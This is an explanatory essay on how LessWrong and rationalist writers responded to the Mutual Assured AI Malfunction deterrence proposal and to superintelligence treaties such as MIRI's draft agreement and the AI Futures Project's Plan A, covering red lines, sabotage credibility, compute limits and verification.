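# How LessWrong and the rationalist community responded to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and to treaties on superintelligence

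## What is MAIM, and how was it presented to LessWrong?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states from racing each other to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The expectation that rivals would sabotage its project is supposed to deter a state from seeking dominance through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The main alternative is a treaty under which governments agree to stop or slow AI development and check that the others comply.

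MAIM and treaties on superintelligence both drew detailed criticism on LessWrong, a community blog about clear reasoning, where people have argued over the dangers of superintelligence since Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). A MIRI team drafted an international agreement in November 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reposts it on LessWrong, reviewed the case for MAIM in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Vice President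 JD Vance read its first scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios's *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group proposed a negotiated slowdown in Plan A.

None of these people speaks for LessWrong, which has no collective position. The evidence is individual posts and their comments, which don't show how common a view is among readers.

### The airstrike in TIME

The argument about force began two years before MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, replied that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years already spent on AI research. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power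 anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track every chip sold. In the sentence that people remember, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

In Yudkowsky's proposal, force would uphold a rule that many states have adopted and that binds the enforcers too. Under MAIM, which needs no such rule, each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, and it may be running a large AI programme of its own when it attacks. The two proposals look more alike to the target, since Yudkowsky's airstrike would hit a state that had never agreed to the rule.

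They also both assume that outsiders can observe some level of AI progress and stop it there, and that stopping it there prevents smarter-than-human AI. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis (2025) starts from the TIME article and spells out that it assumes this.

### How the threat is meant to work

Suppose China sees the United States start a project to build superintelligence. (The roles could be reversed, and Russia could stand in for China.) Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has two terrible outcomes to fear. The Americans may lose control of the system, which would put China in as much danger as everyone else, or they may keep control and gain a lasting monopoly on power. Such a monopoly would probably require a way around China's nuclear deterrent, which Hendrycks concedes is a high bar. He and his colleagues answer that a superintelligence might deliver "superweapons",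 technical advances that would put nuclear deterrence in question. Mowshowitz mentions advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons as candidates.

So China has a reason to act before the project finishes, whether or not it thinks the Americans can control what they are building. One LessWrong commenter saw this as a big selling point, because governments would only have to believe that superintelligence is possible. They would not have to accept that AI might escape human control, which many people on the site have spent years trying to get across.

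*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China also has the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. It predicts that the cost of training runs will rise so sharply that only large, conspicuous facilities can host them. A single determined rival is enough to find such a facility and disrupt it, and can do so in many ways.

Under MAIM, "destabilizing" AI projects, those that could upset the balance of power, would provoke an attack. Abecassis points out that the paper never defines this red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example, on X, of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. This might lead to runaway progress, which most writers call an intelligence explosion and the paper calls "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks expects it to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. An appendix also lists some critical capabilities, including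 expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. MAIM would permit ordinary commercial AI, so it is a much looser constraint than Yudkowsky's moratorium, which would have stopped large training runs whatever their purpose.

The responses form an escalation ladder that runs from covert and limited to open and severe. It starts with espionage and quiet sabotage of a training run, followed by overt cyberattacks. Next are physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, which the authors think are "likely unnecessary". The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. A ladder gives the target chances to back down before matters get worse. Abecassis notes that it also suits an attacker who does not know which measures will work, because the attacker can try the mild ones first.

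Hendrycks and colleagues think states must work to keep MAIM stable. They want states to tell each other in advance what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They want data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people and gives less reason to retaliate. They also want transparency, which they expect states to extract under threat. A government that can sabotage a rival's project can demand inspections in exchange for leaving it alone, and then it need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified.

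### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any first strike brings a devastating reply. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear of retaliation keeps states from launching a nuclear first strike, and fear of sabotage would similarly keep them from bidding for AI dominance. In both cases, the threat alone may be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says the world is already approaching this kind of deterrence in AI.

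MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in important ways. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and can't undo it, so it deters by punishment, which means threatening the attacker with further harm. Most of the MAIM ladder deters by denial, which means making the unwanted act likely to fail. The saboteur also has to move first, before the danger has arrived, which is more like bombing another country's weapons programme than responding to a launch. One LessWrong commenter asked why the superpowers never applied MAIM to each other's nuclear capabilities.

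MAIM also differs from MAD in that it depends on AI projects staying exposed to sabotage, whereas MAD depends on weapons that survive a first strike because no attacker can hit every silo and submarine. Another commenter said, roughly, that China and the United States would deliberately leave their best AI systems open to sabotage so that each has some option besides nuclear war and racing to build superintelligence itself. Neither could then build it without at least the tacit consent of the other. On that reading, each side would have a veto, and the two would have to strike a bargain to use the technology at all. Critics doubt that sabotage is reliable enough to work as a veto.

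### The rest of the strategy, and what it rejects

Deterrence is one of three pillars in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The others are nonproliferation and competitiveness, and Mowshowitz considered both conventional.

Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and rogue states. A threat of sabotage may restrain a superpower, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not think it would reliably restrain a terrorist group. They propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from such groups, much as governments guard the ingredients of chemical and nuclear weapons. That means tracking high-end AI chips, protecting the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that make up a trained system), and having AI companies build in safeguards that catch malicious requests. Mowshowitz connected this to deterrence, on the grounds that mutual restraint makes sense only while few actors are at the frontier.

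Competitiveness covers how a state should strengthen itself in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making advanced chips at home, as insurance against a crisis over Taiwan, and bringing AI into weapons and military command. It also recommends that AI agents have legal duties and that governments use AI to make better decisions and cope with rapid automation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the whole package a multipolar strategy and recommends it over three others. A hands-off strategy would leave AI developers without restrictions, which the paper considers neither credible nor coherent as national security policy. A monopoly strategy would have one state race ahead, perhaps through a secret government programme, and keep its lead permanently. The paper argues that nobody could hide a programme that large, and that rivals would treat it as a threat and escalate.

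A moratorium strategy would halt AI development, either immediately or when systems show hazardous abilities such as hacking or operating autonomously. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects this because states have strong incentives to cheat and no reliable way to catch each other. A LessWrong post, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, quotes the paper as calling a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan"; the wording in the paper's expert version is "more an aspiration than a viable plan". The objection is a serious one for any treaty, but it also poses a problem for MAIM, since a state that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a moratorium will have trouble telling when to sabotage its rival's AI projects.

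### What Hendrycks told LessWrong

On 5 March 2025 Hendrycks brought the paper to the site himself. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, reprinted the executive summary and added commentary on the parts he thought relevant to "this collection of readers". (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

Hendrycks began with security, advising AI companies to worry first about terrorists and disloyal insiders, and only later about a superpower's intelligence services. His stated reason was that keeping out a superpower is extremely hard and arguably much less crucial. MAIM supplies another reason, which Oscar Delaney makes explicit in his review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Weaker defences let rivals see what a project is doing and make cyberattacks on it more effective, so rivals have less need to use missiles.

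Hendrycks then argued that governments can track computing power much as they track fissile material. The list of measures is concrete:

- round-the-clock monitoring of data centres with tamper-evident cameras, backed by physical inspections
- detailed records of who owns which chips, and proof that obsolete ones are out of use
- tougher enforcement of export controls
- security features on the chips themselves, some of which need only a firmware update

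These measures aim at rogue actors. Hendrycks called it "worth considering" whether to deny computing power to major states, but the paper does not focus on that. The great powers' incentives align more easily when terrorists are the target, because each power wants the others to keep track of their own chips, just as Washington wants Moscow to keep track of its plutonium and uranium.

Hendrycks suggested that superpowers use AI to inspect each other. An AI system would examine a rival's code and output a single bit, compliant or not, so that the inspecting government learned nothing else. He urged technical work to develop such systems. This part of the post is the closest to what a treaty would need.

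The last item was an argument against an American "AI Manhattan Project", a crash government programme to build superintelligence first. Its data centres would be easy to find and attack. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Guarding the secrets against a superpower would slow the work and cost a great deal, and protecting a data centre from physical attack would cost more. Meanwhile, rivals would take action of their own. Hendrycks and the advocates of a treaty both opposed such a project.

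LessWrong's moderators curated the post, which marks it as deserving a wider audience. The writer of the curation notice, which also appears on the Alignment Forum copy of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, mentions "various pretty substantial critiques" but praises the effort to explain the stakes to the national security establishment. The writer particularly liked that the paper openly discusses conventional strikes on data centres.

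That remark started a thread about the TIME article. One commenter had heard people call Yudkowsky's mention of military force one of the worst things anyone had done for AI policy. Another, who claimed long familiarity with Washington, saw no problem with it, saying that the gaffe there would be to name a major security threat and then rule out force. A third thought the airstrike and the escalation ladder were similar in the abstract, but that Yudkowsky had left out what would reassure a neutral reader, such as how to reach an agreement, track the chips and detect cheating.

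### A prediction and a recommendation

The curator mainly complained that the authors kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also could not tell whether the paper's account of MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation, and chose to assess it only as a forecast.

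In a later review, Delaney concludes that the authors defend both claims, and calls them descriptive MAIM and normative MAIM. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence on its own. It rests on three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China therefore attacks American AI development, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people try to create such a standoff and keep it stable, because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under the continuing threat of sabotage.

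The paper presents MAIM as both a description and a recommendation. One heading reads "MAIM Is the Default Regime", but the advice on escalation ladders, remote sites and inspections would be pointless if the default were good enough. The *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, from the center's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, describes the paper as "a call to action". In its answers to likely questions, the paper denies advocating attacks, which is consistent with recommending MAIM, since one can want a threat to be credible without wanting anyone to carry it out. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, argues that states will feel the impulse to sabotage a threatening project in any case, and that stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence.

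A reader can accept either claim without the other. Mowshowitz found it strange to assume that MAIM is the default, but still thought it important to have such a plan available. Someone else might expect the sabotage and dread it. Delaney argues that the recommendation depends on questions separate from whether China would attack: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominates.

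## Would threats of sabotage hold back a superintelligence project?

A threat only deters a government that believes it. In a March 2025 review of the MAIM proposal, Mowshowitz listed the beliefs it requires. Each major player must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one rival does too. It must also expect that a rival will escalate if it pursues superintelligence, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. Mowshowitz thought that MAIM does not exist without all of these beliefs, just as MAD would not have existed without its own. He worried most that the threat would be real but nobody would believe it.

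His example was North Korea, which gambled correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the example of Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States has tried to pre-empt. Neither case resembles a confrontation between China and the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Ben Livengood pointed out in the comments under Hendrycks's LessWrong post that the superpowers never launched a first strike on each other's nuclear forces.

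Governments might also fail to see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and military hackers little excuse to prepare attacks on them, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That is a good reason to expect espionage and preparation, but political leaders decide whether to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

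Mowshowitz wanted such a plan available all the same, but called it "a heavy lift" even if everyone involved wanted it to work.

### Where would the red line be?

The most systematic critique comes from Abecassis, who draws on the general literature on deterrence for seven conditions that a deterrent must meet:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
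3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the red line the biggest problem. Hendrycks's example of a red line was AI systems doing AI research without people. By the time that happens, a project may be very close to superintelligence, so a rival would have to notice quickly and act at once. A state can also approach the line through what strategists call salami slicing, automating a little more of the research each month so that no single step seems to justify an attack. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering depends on coding agents.

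Moving the line back to the capabilities that make automated research possible brings other difficulties. A model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend that. A foreign government also has to judge a model's capabilities from outside, when even its developers can't reliably predict them and often increase them after the main training run.

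Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be or has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talking fails, a state can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

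The example of the American power grid counts against the claim that a vague threat can't deter at all. But a foreign government gives up little by leaving the grid alone, so it can stay well short of anything that might provoke a response. An AI developer that was equally cautious would give up commercially valuable progress, so it has a strong reason to find out how far it can go.

Abecassis also argues that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when a rival has crossed the line and so can't make a convincing threat. States could instead threaten things that are easier to see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thinks other states would resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can begin with what each country can do alone and develop into shared verification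 later. Since they describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, spies could perhaps see enough to start the process, though this would get harder as the labs improve their security.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a well-resourced sabotage campaign to delay a project by at least months. Mowshowitz was not sure it would do even that, and did not see what a delay of a few months would achieve. Human saboteurs will probably become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking, and cyberattacks will get harder once the labs defend themselves seriously. Vladimir Nesov objected in a comment on Hendrycks's post that cyberattacks don't disable anything for more than days or weeks.

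Abecassis argues that a project might recover quickly from sabotage, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. They have a good chance of noticing interference and can go back to the last version saved before it. Destroying hardware is harder than corrupting a training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are in many places, differ from one another and belong to different companies, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power.

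Abecassis had also watched war games in which people play the American and Chinese governments during a race to superintelligence. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both of them down. But espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did not halt AI development in any game Abecassis had seen. Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The games are also weak evidence about how well sabotage would work on real AI projects, because its effects in a game depend on what the players and referees believe. They are better evidence about how people behave when they expect AI projects to survive sabotage.

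Iran has since attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026 its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the two countries several times, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* said repairs would take months.

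So physical attacks can disable a data centre for much longer than Nesov expected cyberattacks to. But the facilities hit were commercial cloud data centres, and a developer whose training cluster was hit might move the work elsewhere. The United States had also been bombing Iran since February, so the strikes are evidence of what a country will do to American-owned data centres during a war. They don't show whether a country would start a war over a training run.

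Hendrycks and Khoja's best case for sabotage is about supply chains. They argue that the factories and suppliers behind the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The data centres are so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would take so much time and effort that it would fall behind competitors who didn't bother.

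That argument is about the near term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are sympathetic to MAIM in *Against racing to AGI*, but warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. To avoid this, states would have to deliberately keep their projects vulnerable, which is how Julian Bradshaw, another commenter under Hendrycks's post, understood MAIM. A government would then have to forgo defences its own security officials would normally recommend, and trust its rival to do the same.

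### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state able to sabotage its rival may be deterred by the threat of retaliation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If it keeps foreign hackers away from the power grid, it should also make them more hesitant to attack data centres.

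China may also have a large gap in its options for escalation, between covert sabotage, which may not achieve enough, and an attack that nobody could be sure of containing. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would recognise in flight as non-nuclear. Washington could therefore mistake a conventional strike on a data centre in Texas for the start of a nuclear war.

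American security specialists are considering how to deter sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if anyone steals the weights of its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. If Washington followed this advice, China would risk sanctions or other retaliation for sabotaging American AI projects.

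Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. On this view, the threat is most believable when little time is left to carry it out.

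### Is the prize too large?

Even if a threat of sabotage is believable, Abecassis thinks the prospect of a delay will not deter a state that expects to dominate the world if its project succeeds. The deterring state would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would shift MAIM from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which strategists generally consider less stable and more likely to escalate.

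A March 2025 LessWrong post took this reasoning to its limit by assigning the winner of the race a potentially infinite payoff, which makes racing better than cooperation whatever the other side does. But this assumption guarantees the conclusion. Any chance of an infinite prize has infinite expected value, so even a 99% chance of sabotage would deter no one. Restraint might also lead to superintelligence, later and more safely, in which case its expected value is infinite too and expected value can't rank the two options. The post also grants that superintelligence could kill everyone, which a government would want to weigh against the prize.

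With finite numbers a threat can work. The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose restraint is worth 0 to a state and success is worth 100. If nobody stops the project, the state loses control of the finished system with probability *q*, which is worth −100. With probability *s* a rival sabotages the project before it is finished, which costs 20. On average, racing is worth

100(1 − *s*)(1 − 2*q*) − 20*s*.

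If *q* is 0.1, this comes to 80 − 100*s*, and racing is worthwhile only while *s* is below 0.8. If a government puts *q*, its chance of losing control, at 0.5, success and disaster cancel out, and it has no reason to race even without a threat of sabotage.

The same calculation shows how deterrence by denial turns into deterrence by punishment. If *q* stays at 0.1 but sabotage succeeds only one time in five, the cost of being sabotaged would have to rise from 20 to 320, more than three times the value of success, to make racing a bad bet.

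All this assumes that rivals leave a state alone if it holds back. Suppose instead that a state that holds back is beaten by a rival, a loss of 60, and that a state whose project is sabotaged is also beaten and loses the extra 20 as well.

| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Racing pays if restraint is worth 0 | Racing pays if restraint means losing to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | until *s* reaches 0.8 | until *s* reaches 0.875 |
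| 0.5 | never | until *s* reaches 0.75 |

At *q* = 0.1 little changes. At *q* = 0.5, a state that would have chosen to stay out of the race now joins it unless sabotage is very reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the underlying objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, who argue that a state loses "essentially the same" by halting a project as by having a rival maim it. In the example the two losses differ by only 20, and that difference is all that the threat adds. MAIM is supposed to solve this by being mutual. A state that can also sabotage its rival has less to fear from holding back, so the value of restraint moves back towards 0. But the state then has to trust its own ability to sabotage as well as fear its rival's.

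Formal models of the race differ on how much the fear of disaster restrains it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which removes the risk from their own project. If losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. The model doesn't include sabotage, but it suggests that a mutual pause would be easier to sustain if the winner gained a smaller advantage.

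*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the size of a possible AI disaster does not affect whether a state waits or moves first. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can expect to survive, so the more damage a war would do, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster, because a rival may cause one anyway. The two models differ on whether one country's restraint makes the world safer, which depends on how close its rivals are and whether anything holds them back.

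The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Ben Livengood thought that if China and the United States had very different estimates of the chance of doom, they would be unlikely to let each other see their AI work. In the example, a government that believes *q* is 0.5 may not understand why a rival that believes it is 0.1 is so hard to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced at any cost. That state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. If rivals threatened the riskiest methods most, it might choose safer ones. Refusing inspections and fortifying its data centres would reveal its intentions, so others could decide what to do next. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until something more verifiable replaces it. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence, and easier to defend. But it still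 relies on delays that add up to years, and Abecassis's war games ended in two slower races.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney estimated the probability of each of the three premises of descriptive MAIM: 70% that China expects to lose nearly all its power, 60% that it then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and 60% that the United States then backs down. Treating the premises as "largely independent", Delaney multiplied the probabilities and described the result, about 25%, as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

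The assumption of independence is either unnecessary or wrong. If the second and third figures are conditional on the earlier premises, as Delaney says, multiplying the three figures is correct however closely the events are linked. If they are closer to separate guesses, the links matter a great deal, because three events with chances of 70%, 60% and 60% could all happen together as much as 60% of the time, or never. Delaney describes one link: China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. A commenter on the essay expected the premises to be very highly correlated, because China would keep up a campaign of cyberattacks only if it was working. Links like these would raise the chance of all three happening together.

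The 25% is also better read as a rough chance that China attacks and the United States then settles. The chance that MAIM delays superintelligence by six months should be higher, if one accepts Delaney's inputs. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so those inputs imply a 42% chance of one (0.7 × 0.6). The last factor adds only whether the United States then gives way. The product also leaves out deterrence at its most successful, in which the United States expects an attack and never races at all. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the second premise requires attacks.

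### An earlier red line

Abecassis proposes to make deterrence work by moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a large data centre far more easily than they can judge how much of a lab's research is automated. A state that crossed such a line would still be a long way from superintelligence, so its rivals would have time to respond more than once, and a delay of several months would not need to be decisive. Abecassis accepts that the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

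Hendrycks and Khoja allow that an intelligence explosion may be too late a trigger. In that case, they write, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The disagreement is then mainly about which red line to start with.

Drawing a red line early in a project makes the threat of sabotage harder to believe, because bombing a half-built data centre looks like an unprovoked attack on a business, while bombing a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence might look like self-defence. States could change that by agreeing beforehand that nobody may build such a data centre, but that agreement would already be close to a treaty.

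## What would a treaty forbid, and would it last?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could go on using existing AI systems.

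### The MIRI agreement

The agreement would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same computing power produces more capable systems.

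MIRI's announcement on LessWrong gave only these two limits. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, also lists a ban on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, above 10²³ FLOP. Without a separate limit, a developer could spend up to 10²⁴ FLOP improving an existing model. MIRI may have left this detail out of the announcement.

An outsider can't easily see how many operations a training run has used, so the agreement would control the chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any cluster equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared data centres. A run above the monitoring threshold would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a joint technical body could pause it.

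Limits on chips would not work for long if researchers found ways to train the same system with far less computing power. The agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread across many sites. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The team thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This is the least finished part of the draft, and one team member admitted on LessWrong that they had no good answers yet about the details.

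A state could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, and the other members could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. As in Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, they would use force to uphold an agreed rule, and inspections would help show whether anyone had broken it.

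### Why sixteen chips?

One LessWrong commenter thought the limit on unmonitored chips was too strict. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers get half of that in practice, sixteen chips perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so sixteen chips would need about 1,980 years to match one.

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 64 chips |
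|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 14 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban starts) | 4 years | 1 year |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest runs in 2025) | 1,980 years | 495 years |

The commenter reasoned that the largest models had not caused a catastrophe, so it would be enough to keep small clusters fifty years away from matching them. A limit of 64 chips would do that, the commenter argued, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. A member of MIRI's team answered that the team was trying to prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that this explained most of the disagreement. The team member added that an H100 runs about twice as fast with the less precise arithmetic now used in training, which would halve all the times in the table.

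MIRI has the stronger argument here, because algorithms would probably improve more than tenfold in fifty years. If they improved a hundredfold, 64 chips could match the best models of 2025 in five years. The commenter's stronger point is that training a frontier model takes more memory than such a small cluster has.

The table also shows a weakness in the treaty, since sixteen unmonitored chips can pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks. At that scale, the treaty depends on developers reporting themselves. A hundred hidden clusters of that size working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, which is a good reason to restrict research on training across many sites.

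### Plan A and its alternatives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would use similar inspections to let AI advance slowly. It presents the plan as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can audit. AI then advances quickly until it is as capable as top human experts, and then the governments pause. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

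Companies would have to publish their algorithms and training code, but not their models' weights. Outsiders could then check claims about safety, and companies would gain less from inventing methods that competitors could copy at once. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since conceded on a podcast that regulation will have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress.

Publication also helps anyone cheating on the treaty. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post by one of Plan A's authors, estimates that a secret project could use about 38% of the world's AI progress under full publication, but only 7% under strict secrecy. The author accepts the higher figure because strict secrecy would leave the public with almost none of the information it needs to judge the risks.

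The scenario also describes four alternatives, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises:

- Plan B: the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to buy time.
- Plan C: the United States uses up its lead over China to make AI safer.
- Plan D: the United States races to superintelligence, which is roughly the present course.
- Plan S: governments shut down the development of more advanced AI.

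### Shut it down or slow it down?

Supporters of a shutdown and supporters of a controlled slowdown both want governments to track AI chips and expect someone to build superintelligence eventually. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, listed their disagreements in the comments under MIRI's announcement. Some of these turned out to matter little. For example, one supporter of the slowdown thought a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one, but was willing to compromise on this to improve the chances of solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue its builders' goals.

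That supporter's main question was how long a deal could hold. A shutdown might have to last decades, and similar regimes had often broken down in war games. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk stayed the same each year, the deal would have a 25% chance of lasting twenty years and about a 12% chance of lasting thirty.

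The post concludes that a shutdown is worse than Plan A, but Plan A also needs a deal that lasts ten years. The post puts the chance of a great future at 95% if Plan A goes as the scenario describes, and at 20% if nobody slows down. The 95% assumes that the deal survives, and the odds of that are about even, so the figure overstates the chance that Plan A would succeed if governments tried it.

Supporters of Plan A accept the risks of stronger AI because they hope it can do much of the alignment research. The post suggests this research might take people hundreds or thousands of years, in which case five years with capable AI assistants could achieve more than ten years without them. Arnold reported the opposing view, that an AI able to do the hard parts would already be too dangerous to trust. A supporter who replied was not confident that people could control such systems, but said Plan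 A could fall back on enhancing human intelligence if they couldn't.

Supporters of the slowdown also complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit strategy. Arnold thought it had as much of one as Plan A, since the international body could relax the limits once developers made a convincing case that their systems were safe. One supporter answered that this would just be Plan A after a delay in which the treaty had held back safety research.

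The text of the agreement partly supports Arnold. MIRI says the technical body could authorise some specialised training runs for safety, and that the United States and China could amend the agreement by consensus. But either country could block an amendment, so a government that wanted to resume development might have to withdraw from the agreement.

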